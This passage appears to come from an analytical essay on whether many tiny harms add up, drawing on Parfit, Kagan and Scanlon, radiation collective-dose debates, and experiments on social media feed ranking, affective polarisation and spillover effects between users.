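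Gunnemyr (2024) argues in *Making a vague difference* that both sides are partly right. On the leading theories of vagueness, every such case has a threshold, as Kagan says, but it may be one that nobody can perceive. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing that threshold may do no harm. Some experimental evidence suggests that people perceive more than they realise. In *Successful Discrimination of Tiny Numerical Differences*, more than 400 adults glanced at two collections of dots and judged which had more. They did better than chance on every comparison, however close. But judging dots is different from feeling pain, and people could score slightly above chance over many trials without seeing a difference on any one of them.

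Kagan's expected-harm argument also has a practical limit. He concedes that a customer who knew she was buying the 67th chicken of the day, with no more sales to come, would do no harm. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses the broader worry that spare stock in a supply chain may give people good reason to think they are far from any threshold.

A regulator decides about all the uses of a product together, and everybody agrees that a thousand switches hurt, so the regulator does not have to settle who is right about the switches. The cases show that uses can do harm together even when no single use makes a noticeable difference.

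### Small losses to many people

The thought experiments give less support to aggregate harm than they first appear to, because in them many tiny causes add up to a substantial loss for each victim. Each of Glover's villagers loses a whole lunch, and each of Parfit's victims ends up in severe pain. If a feed wastes two minutes of each person's day, nobody ends up with a serious loss, however many people use it. The cases therefore apply most directly to harm that accumulates in one user, where many slight exposures leave the same person badly off.

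Parfit came close to saying this himself. In the 1988 draft, he compared pairs of cases in which the same total harm reaches people either one to one, as in the first raid, or many to many, as in the second. He held that the acts in each pair are equally wrong. In a footnote, he argued that this does not conflict with the common view that no number of minor benefits can outweigh a great burden on a few people, because the harm is distributed in the same way in both cases. He left open whether many slight losses are as bad as a few severe ones.

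Parfit's nearest case to a large platform is the "Single Torturer", who acts alone on a thousand victims already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, making each victim's pain worse by an amount too small to notice. Similarly, a social media feed may only add to political hostility that existed before social media. Parfit was inclined to think the lone torturer acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed and called their view "not implausible". The question has stayed open, and *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* asks whether a negligible harm to each of many people could ever be as seriously wrong as a substantial harm to one.

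The best-known case against summing is from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on Jones's arm, crushing his hand and giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him now, which would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, or wait an hour until the match ends. Scanlon holds that they should free him at once, no matter how many people are watching. On his theory, people must be able to justify their conduct to each affected person individually, and no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's.

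Applied strictly, this method makes it hard to explain why rescuers should save five lives instead of one. Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) therefore defends limited aggregation, which adds people's claims together only if they are strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. His test is roughly whether a person may avoid the smaller loss instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches outweighs a death. A person may perhaps refuse to give up a leg to save a stranger's life, in which case enough lost legs could outweigh a death.

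Alastair Norcross had already objected, in *Comparing Harms* (1997), that societies make the trade Scanlon forbids. A much lower speed limit would save lives, and countries decline to impose one mainly because it would inconvenience many drivers. Defenders of Scanlon can answer that each driver accepts a small risk in return for his own convenience, whereas Jones gets nothing from the broadcast, though this answer works less well for pedestrians.

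Even if limited aggregation is correct, a regulator may still add up trivial losses, as long as the total isn't used to outweigh a grave one. If making a feed less absorbing would only reduce advertising revenue and make users' evenings slightly duller, the claims on both sides are small and the regulator may total them. The view matters more when budgets are limited. On this view, an authority that could investigate either wasted time on feeds or a hiring tool that shuts disabled applicants out of work should choose the hiring tool, however many minutes the feeds waste.

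### When the result is one public harm

For Kagan, a distorted election is an ordinary case of a small chance of a large effect. It is not a heap of small losses, so the objection to heaps may not apply to it. Parfit calculated that if a single voter has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and there are two hundred million Americans, voting is worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half the burden of voting. A platform that moved thousands of votes in one direction would be far more likely than any single voter to decide a close race, and its expected harm would be correspondingly greater.

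Under limited aggregation, the seriousness of a distorted election depends on what the winner does. If the wrong government closes hospitals or starts a war, some people suffer grave harm, and the regulator can point to their claims without adding up everyone else's slight annoyance. If the two candidates would have governed almost identically, each citizen seems to have only a minor complaint. Someone who accepts Smuha's idea of societal harm can still call the distortion serious in itself, because a fair election is something citizens share, not a good divided among them.

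Polarisation is harder to classify. If each citizen's warmth towards the other party falls by one point, the result looks like many trivial changes. It becomes a public harm if it leads to consequences such as violence or a legislature that cannot pass a budget. Critics who want to avoid the dispute about whether trivial effects add up need evidence of such consequences, which surveys of feelings do not provide.

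### Tiny radiation doses and small effect sizes

Scientists have debated a version of this question about radiation. In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) took up Parfit's question after the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal, which reportedly did slight harm to many people who felt nothing. For planning purposes, radiation protection bodies assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at very low doses. Suppose 100 million people each receive an extra 10 microsieverts, about what they get from natural sources in a day or two. Their collective dose is 1,000 person-sieverts. At the usual estimate of about a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, that would cause about 50 fatal cancers.

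The International Commission on Radiological Protection advises against that last step. In Publication 103 (2007), it says it is unreasonable to calculate cancer deaths by adding up trivial doses across a large population. The Commission objects because the calculation conceals large biological and statistical uncertainties. It does not claim that a death matters less when the dose was small, and it still uses collective dose to compare protective measures. In its 2012 report, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation likewise declined to recommend estimating health effects by multiplying very low doses by large numbers of people. Parfit also set radiation apart from his puzzle, because cancer is a harm the victim certainly notices, even if nobody can trace its cause.

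The warning also applies to feeds, because multiplying an estimate by the number of users multiplies its error too, so the total is no more certain than the original estimate. Suppose a study finds that a feature wastes one minute per person per day, give or take two. Across 100 million users, the total could range from 300 million minutes lost each day to 100 million minutes saved.

Psychologists have a similar dispute about small effect sizes. Friedrich Götz, Samuel Gosling and Peter Rentfrow argued in *Small Effects* (2022) that small effects are the indispensable foundation of psychology. They held that complex psychological phenomena, like many genetic traits, have many small causes, and that small effects become consequential at scale and over time. Farid Anvari and colleagues replied in *Not All Effects Are Indispensable* (2023) that the comparison with genetics is misleading, and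 that anyone who calls a small effect important must give evidence or at least falsifiable reasoning, since otherwise people could call any effect important by appealing to scale.

Anvari and colleagues have the stronger argument when it comes to regulation. People may get used to a feature or compensate for it elsewhere, so an effect measured over a week may not last a year. Götz and colleagues are right that a small effect can matter, but a regulator would still have to explain how a particular effect accumulates and what observation would show that it does not.

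### Counting small benefits too

If tiny harms count, so do tiny benefits, and Parfit's principle covers both. In his companion case to the torturers, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand men suffering from thirst in the desert. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint more, yet everyone should clearly pour. Anyone who cites the torturers to show that a feed's tiny harms add up must therefore also count its tiny benefits. An assistant that saved 100 million people three minutes a day would more than outweigh a feed that wasted two minutes a day for each of them.

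The simplest reply is to accept this and compare total harm with total benefit. Kagan condemns an act only when its expected bad results exceed the good ones, and a regulator could apply the same test. Critics of risk tiers can still object in principle, because per-use assessment leaves out both totals. But they can no longer argue for restriction from a large total harm alone.

Some people think a harm matters more than a benefit of the same size, which is plausible when the two fall on different people but much less so when one user chooses a product and receives both. It is therefore often more useful to ask who gets the benefit and who suffers the harm. Parfit describes a commuter who saves himself some time by driving but delays a hundred others by twenty seconds each, over half an hour in total. A feed could work in the same way if it entertained its users but stirred up hostility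 that spread to people who had never opened it.

Limited aggregation offers another reply, at least where a few people come to grave harm. On this view, small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh such a harm. Scanlon's football viewers each gain only a small benefit, so however many there are, their enjoyment does not outweigh Jones's pain. Likewise, if an assistant contributed to psychotic episodes in a handful of users, the mild convenience of everyone else would not outweigh that harm. Philosophers disagree about whether this still holds when nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, since each user then faces only a minute risk and may gladly accept it. The reasoning can also favour the assistant. If it alerted one user in 100,000 to a cancer that doctors had missed, no amount of users' wasted time would justify withdrawing it.

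## What experiments on single users show about feeds and polarisation

The third premise is that social media feeds or general-purpose assistants do produce serious harm to a population. For feeds, researchers have mostly tested this by measuring affective polarisation. Their strongest method is the user-level experiment, which changes the feed for randomly chosen users and leaves everyone else's the same. Because the choice is random, any later difference between the groups' attitudes must come from the change or from luck, and statisticians can estimate how large a difference luck would produce. These experiments largely miss spillover, because the people around each participant still use the ordinary feed.

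### How engagement ranking works

In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm estimated the probability of ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and staying on the tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Such algorithms typically score a post by multiplying each probability by a weight the company has chosen and adding up the results.

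Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 20. A holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.12. An insult aimed at the other political party, with a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, scores 0.44. The insult appears above the photo even if most of the replies are angry and nobody at the company wants to promote hostile posts.

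Milli and colleagues studied what Twitter's algorithm selected for 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the other political side than the newest tweets did, and made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about that side. Participants gave these ratings just after reading each tweet, so the feelings may not have lasted.

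The same survey helps to answer whether users would reject the feed that their own clicks produce, a question raised by Kahn's tyranny of small decisions. Overall, participants liked the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the newest ones, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Asking users what they want may not solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by users' stated preferences, hostility fell, but almost entirely because people saw fewer attacks on their own side. They saw about as many on the other side as before.

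### How researchers measure affective polarisation

Researchers usually measure polarisation with a "feeling thermometer". People rate how warmly they feel towards each party's supporters, from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and researchers subtract the rating for the other party from the rating for the person's own. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 35 has a gap of 40 points.

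That is close to the American average in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The standard deviation there was 35 points, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is about 3.5 points. For comparison, the gap in the United States has widened by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades. Many researchers combine the thermometer with other questions, such as how comfortable people would be with friends from the other party, so conversions between studies are rough.

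The gap can shrink because people warm to their opponents or because they cool towards their own party. The gap also measures only feelings. Political scientists disagree about whether hostile feelings lead people to support violence or undemocratic behaviour.

### The 2020 election studies

The largest experiments came from a project by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and academics around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting users on both platforms with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their affective polarisation did not change significantly.

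In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether people become more polarised when their feeds surround them with their own side. The experiment covered 23,377 Facebook users from late September to late December 2020. For half of them, the researchers lowered the feed ranking of all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. Such sources then supplied 36% of what these users saw, compared with 54% in the control group.

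The researchers found no measurable change in any of the eight political attitudes they had chosen in advance, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations in either direction. An effect of that size would still be substantial, at about 4 points on the thermometer scale used by Stray and colleagues, or seven years of the American trend. For affective polarisation, though, Nyhan and colleagues calculated that their sample was large enough to detect an effect as small as 0.019 standard deviations, so they would probably have detected a sizeable one.

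A more drastic test is to take users off the platform altogether. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid 27% of participants to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before election day, and the rest for one week. The effects on affective polarisation were precisely estimated and close to zero.

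By contrast, in an earlier and smaller experiment by some of the same researchers, people who left Facebook for a month before the 2018 midterm elections became less polarised. In *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Matthew Gentzkow suggests that people may hear so much about politics during a presidential campaign that Facebook adds little.

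### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Meta introduced 63 emergency measures connected with the election from around early November 2020, according to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney. Some changed the news feed algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for these changes. The measures systematically reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed, so readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm showed just as little of it.

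*Science*, which had published the original study, printed the criticism with an editorial titled "Context matters in social media". According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta replied that it had been forthcoming. UCD, the Dublin university where one of the critics works, noted in a statement that Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors. However, the company had no right to approve the study before publication, according to the paper itself.

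The objection limits what the experiment can show but does not make it invalid. Both groups were studied over the same weeks, so the comparison was fair, but for about half of that time it was with an unusually cautious algorithm. If the normal algorithm polarises people more, the experiment could have missed that. However, Bagchi and colleagues measured misinformation and did not show that anyone's attitudes would have been different under the normal algorithm. Their objection also hardly affects the deactivation study, because the six weeks without Facebook or Instagram were over by election day.

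### Later experiments on YouTube and X

Newer studies avoid this problem because researchers ran them without a platform's cooperation. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built their own version of YouTube's interface and altered its recommendations to imitate filter bubbles and "rabbit holes" of increasingly extreme videos. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, the recommendations changed what people watched but had limited effects on their policy views. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of years of use.

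Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, varied how many hostile political posts people saw. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) whose feeds contained at least 5% political content. A language model classed a political post as hostile if it expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence or opposition to bipartisanship. After three days of normal use, a browser extension re-sorted the feeds for a week, pushing hostile posts far down for some people and adding about eleven a day for others. Each group had its own control group.

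People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data) from 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw more felt 2.5 points colder (interval 0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because two separate experiments produced opposite effects, each in the expected direction. Reducing hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, though the researchers found no such effect in the survey afterwards.

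This experiment shows that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents, but not that X's own algorithm makes users more polarised, because the control groups used that algorithm and nobody had a feed without an algorithm.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm off and of switching it on. Neither changed affective polarisation. Switching it on had an estimated effect of −0.004 standard deviations on an index that also included party identification.

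Switching the algorithm on did move opinions about policies and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, these users were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

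The longest experiment is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to design less divisive rankings, and tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 participants, between September 2024 and February 2025. One ranking moved posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning up the feed, and moved posts with insults and outrage down. Another added posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum.

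An index of affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankings (95% interval about 0.003 to 0.051). The thermometer gap alone narrowed by 1.5 points, but its interval includes zero. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in support for partisan violence, empathy with the other party or knowledge of the news. Only 3,739 participants answered the last survey, though people dropped out at similar rates in each group. The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the normal feeds on their phones, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

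| Study | Platform and year | Change to the feed | Time with the change | Effect on feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Newest posts first | 3 months | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | One-third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | No measurable change |
| Allcott and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | No access to the account | 6 weeks | Close to zero |
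| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off | 7 weeks | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Fewer hostile posts | 1 week | Other party 2.1 points warmer (0.15 to 4.06) |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | More hostile posts | 1 week | Other party 2.5 points colder (0.17 to 4.79) |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five less divisive rankings | 3 to 4 months | Gap 1.5 points narrower (3.0 narrower to 0.1 wider) |

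### Why the results differ

The results most likely differ because the experiments changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91%. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced content from like-minded sources, the share of uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81%, a drop of about one post a day. A chronological feed may also have effects that cancel out, since on Facebook it showed users less uncivil content but more political content and more untrustworthy content. Hostility may not be the whole explanation, though. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding reliable news reduced polarisation about as much as ranking insults and outrage lower did, even though it removed nothing from the feed.

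The platforms also differ in how much political content users see. In 2020, it made up about 7% of what the median American Facebook user saw. Piccardi and colleagues studied X users whom they had selected partly for having political feeds, and political content made up 32% of what those users saw. A change to political posts can therefore affect a larger share of feeds like theirs.

Gentzkow's explanation about presidential campaigns cannot account for the whole pattern, because the two experiments that reduced polarisation also took place around a presidential election. It may also matter that most of the experiments took something away from people who had used a platform for years. If early use of a feed changes whom people follow and what they believe, removing the algorithm later may not undo those changes. Gauthier and colleagues' results for policy opinions fit this explanation, and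 Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure the effects of earlier Facebook use.

The experiments give some reason to doubt that the effects of feeds grow steadily over time. Critics often argue that effects too small to see over a few weeks could become large over several years. Seeing fewer hostile posts made people about 2 points warmer towards the other party within a week. At that pace, the effect would reach nearly 30 points after fourteen weeks, but the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found a change of 1.5 points after roughly that long. The rankings and survey measures were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that such an effect levels off. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. Nyhan and colleagues also found no sign that the effect of their change depended on how long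 people had been on Facebook.

These experiments don't rule out a slow effect over ten years, particularly on people who join a platform as teenagers. To test for one, researchers would have to assign new users to different feeds and keep them on those feeds for years, while the platform, its users and national politics changed.

### One effect across a platform's users

According to Nyhan and colleagues, 231 million people in the United States used Facebook each month in late 2020. Suppose a less divisive ranking narrowed every user's thermometer gap by 1.48 points, the average reduction in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The mean gap would fall from 40.4 points to 39.0, a change hardly anyone would notice.

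Suppose also that users' gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 35 points. The share of users with a gap above 80 points, who love their own party and detest the other, would then fall from about 13.0% to 12.1%, or by about 2 million people. The ends of the confidence interval would correspond to about 4 million fewer people and roughly 80,000 more.

This calculation assumes that every user supports a party, that Facebook users in general would respond like volunteers who had their feeds on three platforms altered on their computers, and that everyone's gap changes by the same amount and stays changed. The bell curve is only approximate, because no gap can exceed 100 points. Changing the phone feeds as well, or counting spillover, might make the effect larger.

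Even if all the assumptions hold, the figure of 2 million people makes the effect sound larger than it is. Each of them has moved by 1.48 points, perhaps from 81 to just below 80, and a cut-off of 60 or 90 would give a different number. The calculation shows that a small average change can noticeably reduce the number of people with extreme scores, but not that the people who cross the cut-off behave differently.

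The result also depends on which feeds are compared. It estimates how much polarisation a specially designed ranking could remove, which may be more than engagement ranking added. Guess et al. and Gauthier et al. compared engagement ranking with a simple chronological feed and found no effect on affective polarisation, so there was no effect to multiply across users. Critics who say that a feed harms society should therefore specify the alternative feed they are comparing it with.

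### Whether small effects mean there is little harm to miss

Sceptics take these results at face value. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), a review of the research, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues dispute the common view that a typical user comes across a great deal of harmful material, mostly because algorithms promote it. They also reject the idea that polarisation and other problems in society stem mainly from social media. They find that exposure to false and inflammatory material is low and concentrated among a narrow fringe of people with strong motives to look for it. If they are right, risk tiers that leave out feeds miss little where polarisation is concerned. Anyone worried about the fringe could study those users directly, without adding up effects across a whole population.

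One reply is that researchers can count only the content they recognise as harmful. According to the UTS commentary, Meta's estimates of "untrustworthy" content covered sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged and treated everything else as trustworthy. The commentary cites an estimate that misleading posts about COVID vaccines that fact-checkers missed had 46 times as much overall impact as the posts they flagged. This resembles Rose's finding that most cases of a disease can come from the many people at low risk, but no similar estimate exists for polarisation.

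In Paul's article *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, researchers who studied the site argue that even low levels of algorithmic amplification can do damage across its vast user base and over time. Anvari and colleagues would point out that people could say this about any effect, however small. The argument is stronger when an experiment has measured the effect, as Piccardi and colleagues did for hostile posts, than when several large experiments have found no effect.

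The evidence on affective polarisation currently favours the sceptics. Researchers who compared the platforms' own algorithms with chronological feeds found no measurable effect over weeks or months, and the specially designed rankings that did reduce polarisation produced small changes with wide intervals. But a feed could contribute to a serious harm without being its main cause, and critics of risk tiers need only show that the contribution is large enough to matter.

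Their best evidence may be the shift in policy opinions that Gauthier and colleagues found on X. Unlike polarisation, which pushes the two sides apart, this shift went in one direction and so could change the result of a close vote. Researchers can detect it in an experiment on individual users without waiting for an election. However, the experiment did not show that people voted differently, and their party identification stayed the same. The shift also appeared only among people who had previously chosen the chronological feed, a quarter of the sample, and mainly among Republicans and independents. It is unknown whether X's algorithm once had the same effect on everyone else, because by 2023 most users had already been reading the posts it selected for years.

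## Effects of feeds that appear only when many people are exposed

Experiments on individual users measure a feed's effect on one person in a society that already uses it, which may differ from the feed's effect on that society.

### The no-interference assumption

User-level experiments assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. This assumption, called no interference, is reasonable for headache pills but fails for vaccines, because vaccinating one person also protects the people nearby. It probably fails for feeds too, because their users talk to each other.

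Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, compares two hypothetical trials. In one, researchers ask a single student in each high school to quit social media; in the other, they ask every student in some of the schools. A girl who quits alone may still see posts on her friends' phones, become anxious because they are, and miss the plans they make online. If the whole school quit, she would avoid all three problems, so the second trial could find a much larger benefit.

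An experiment can even find no effect when a feed has shifted the whole population. Suppose that before a country had social media, its average citizen felt 40 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. Now everyone uses a feed. Reading it does not directly change anyone's feelings, but newspapers and politicians have noticed that angry posts spread furthest and have become angrier in print and on television, which has raised the average gap to 45 points. A researcher pays 1,000 randomly chosen people to leave the feed and compares them with 1,000 who stay. Both groups see the same angry articles and speeches, so both average 45. The researcher reports no effect, although the feed has raised polarisation by five points.

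In symbols, let *x* be 1 for a person who uses the feed and 0 for one who does not, and let *X* be the share of the population that uses it. Let *d* be the direct effect of using the feed and *s* the effect of living where everybody uses it. Then:

Person's gap = 40 + *dx* + *sX*

The researcher's two groups differ in *x* but share the same *X*, so subtracting one average from the other leaves only *d*. Introducing the feed to the whole country raises the gap by *d* + *s*, which in the example is 0 + 5. Per-use assessment has the same limit, because an assessor who asks what each use does to the user is also looking for *d*.

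A test can also overstate an effect. If ranking a few politicians' posts higher doubles their audience, they may have taken that audience from their rivals, in which case the gain would vanish once every politician had the same boost. Facebook has reported interference in its ranking experiments both through users' connections and through competition, according to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026).

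Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, expect spillover to push most social media results towards zero, and suggest that many null findings are artefacts of this. That is plausible for moods and opinions that friends pass on. But if critics of feeds explain every null result by unmeasured spillover, no experiment could count against their theory, so they need evidence about *s* itself.

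Ordinary experiments reveal little about *s*, partly because researchers take care to prevent interference. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), a trial of article feeds, defends its results by noting that fewer than 10% of each user's peers took part. This protects the estimate of *d*, but because more than 90% of the peers kept the ordinary system, the trial could reveal almost nothing about *s*. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), an experiment on Facebook comments, researchers hid new comments so that participants could not influence each other. They acknowledge that this leaves out what happens in a real discussion, where early comments draw replies and the mix of opinions shifts.

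### Parallel worlds and friends' votes

A researcher studying how people influence each other ideally needs several copies of the same society. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built some online. They let 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

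In every world, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among people who chose independently, and the hits differed from world to world. The best songs, judged by the independent listeners' choices, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment, the site listed songs in order of downloads, a simple kind of engagement ranking, instead of scattering them over a grid. Success became more unequal and harder to predict. A researcher who studied listeners in only one world could not have known that the same crowd could have produced different hits.

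In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the download counts shown to some of their 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity gradually became real.

Random assignment makes these results causal, but only for an artificial market in songs. Comparisons between whole worlds have a sample of eight, however many people listened. The second experiment changed the page's layout as well as the order of the songs, so ranking may not explain the whole difference. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where people discuss songs and companies advertise them.

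An experiment on Facebook provided evidence that a message's effects on offline behaviour can spread between users. On the day of the 2010 US congressional election, a message encouraged 61 million users to vote. Bond and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, estimated that it led to about 60,000 extra votes from people who saw it and 280,000 from their close friends. They found that nearly all the influence between friends passed between close friends. National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* puts the total at about 0.14% of all votes cast.

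Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and matched 15 million users to public voting records. The message was assigned at random, so they could compare people who had many treated friends with people who had few. It raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points among those assigned to receive it (95% interval 0.03 to 0.44). Each close friend who was assigned a banner raised a person's turnout by a further 0.10 points. To test whether chance could explain the effect per friend, the researchers reshuffled the assignments 1,000 times, and 99% of the reshuffles gave an effect between −0.09 and 0.07 points.

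The average user had about five close friends, so the effect through friends was roughly 0.5 points and the whole effect roughly 0.74. A simple comparison of treated and untreated users would have found about a third of the whole effect. Both effects are causal, but the estimated total of 270,000 extra votes extrapolates from 13 states. The result is also hard to apply to ranking, because the message that spread was a banner above the feed, while posts inside the feed about friends who had voted produced no detectable spillover. The experiments measured turnout and did not show that either party gained, which would be necessary for the message to tip an election.

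If hostility spread as readily as the urge to vote, a feed's total effect would be about three times its direct effect, and the 1.5-point narrowing in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would become about 4.5 points. This kind of spillover is unlikely to hide a large effect behind the null results for engagement ranking, because friends can hardly pass on hostility that the feed did not cause. A large hidden effect would more probably come through something that reaches users and non-users alike, such as the angrier newspapers in the invented country.

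### Facebook's arrival at colleges

Between February 2004 and September 2006, Facebook opened to American colleges one after another, and students joined quickly and in large numbers. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the opening dates for 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national survey of students' health. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. For example, if depression rose by five percentage points at colleges with Facebook and three at colleges without it, they would attribute the two-point difference to Facebook.

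Facebook's arrival at a college worsened an index of students' poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, and is about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Because whole colleges joined, the estimate combines Facebook's direct effect on each student (*d*) with students' effects on each other (*s*), and does not show how large each was.

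Colleges were not randomly assigned to get Facebook early or late, so the finding is causal only if mental health at the two groups of colleges would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Braghieri and colleagues checked this in several ways, such as comparing students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time. They also calculate that Facebook accounts for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students over two decades, but this figure is only suggestive because it depends on what they call relatively strong assumptions.

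*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, notes that Facebook had no content feed or general photo sharing during the period studied. The study is good evidence that a social network can harm a whole community, but without a feed to examine, it is poor evidence about engagement ranking.

Braghieri and colleagues cite other studies of social media roll-outs. Economists who traced the expansion of Twitter and of VK, a Russian social network, found that social media use increased hate crimes. Others found that VK increased participation in protests, which many people would count as a benefit. These studies also estimate the effect of a platform's spread. None compares different ways of ranking posts across whole communities, which is the comparison critics of engagement ranking need.

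### Experiments on groups in 2025 and 2026

Randomising whole groups avoids having to assume parallel trends, but it is hard on a live network, where almost every group has ties to others. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, tried it on X in Nigeria. They sorted users who had engaged with ethnic hate speech into 4,253 clusters of accounts that often mentioned each other, and randomly chose clusters to receive videos in which celebrities discouraged hatred. They then switched 18% of individual assignments, so that some people received the videos while most of their neighbours did not, and others did not receive them while most of their neighbours did.

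The researchers analysed 73,136 users and found that those assigned to the videos posted 2.5% less hate. They found no spillover between participants, perhaps because only 3.39% of the accounts that participants reposted were in the trial. But they did find spillover when they followed 400 accounts outside the trial whose posts participants had often reposted. When a larger share of an account's audience had been assigned to the videos, fewer of its usual reposters shared its hateful posts. This drop included people outside the trial, who never received a video.

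Jahani and colleagues suspect that X's ranking caused this by showing posts to fewer people once participants stopped reposting them. If so, one user's behaviour changed another's feed without any contact between them. Chance determined how much of each audience received the videos, so the spillover itself is causal, but the ranking's role is an inference because the researchers could not observe it. Their estimate that hateful reposts of these accounts fell by roughly 53% is also less certain, because it extrapolates the effect of one percentage point of audience to a much wider range.

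The channel is plausible on other platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on video recommendations, notes that a recommender system learns from all its users' data, so a change for some users can alter what the others see. The paper therefore treats its estimates as lower bounds.

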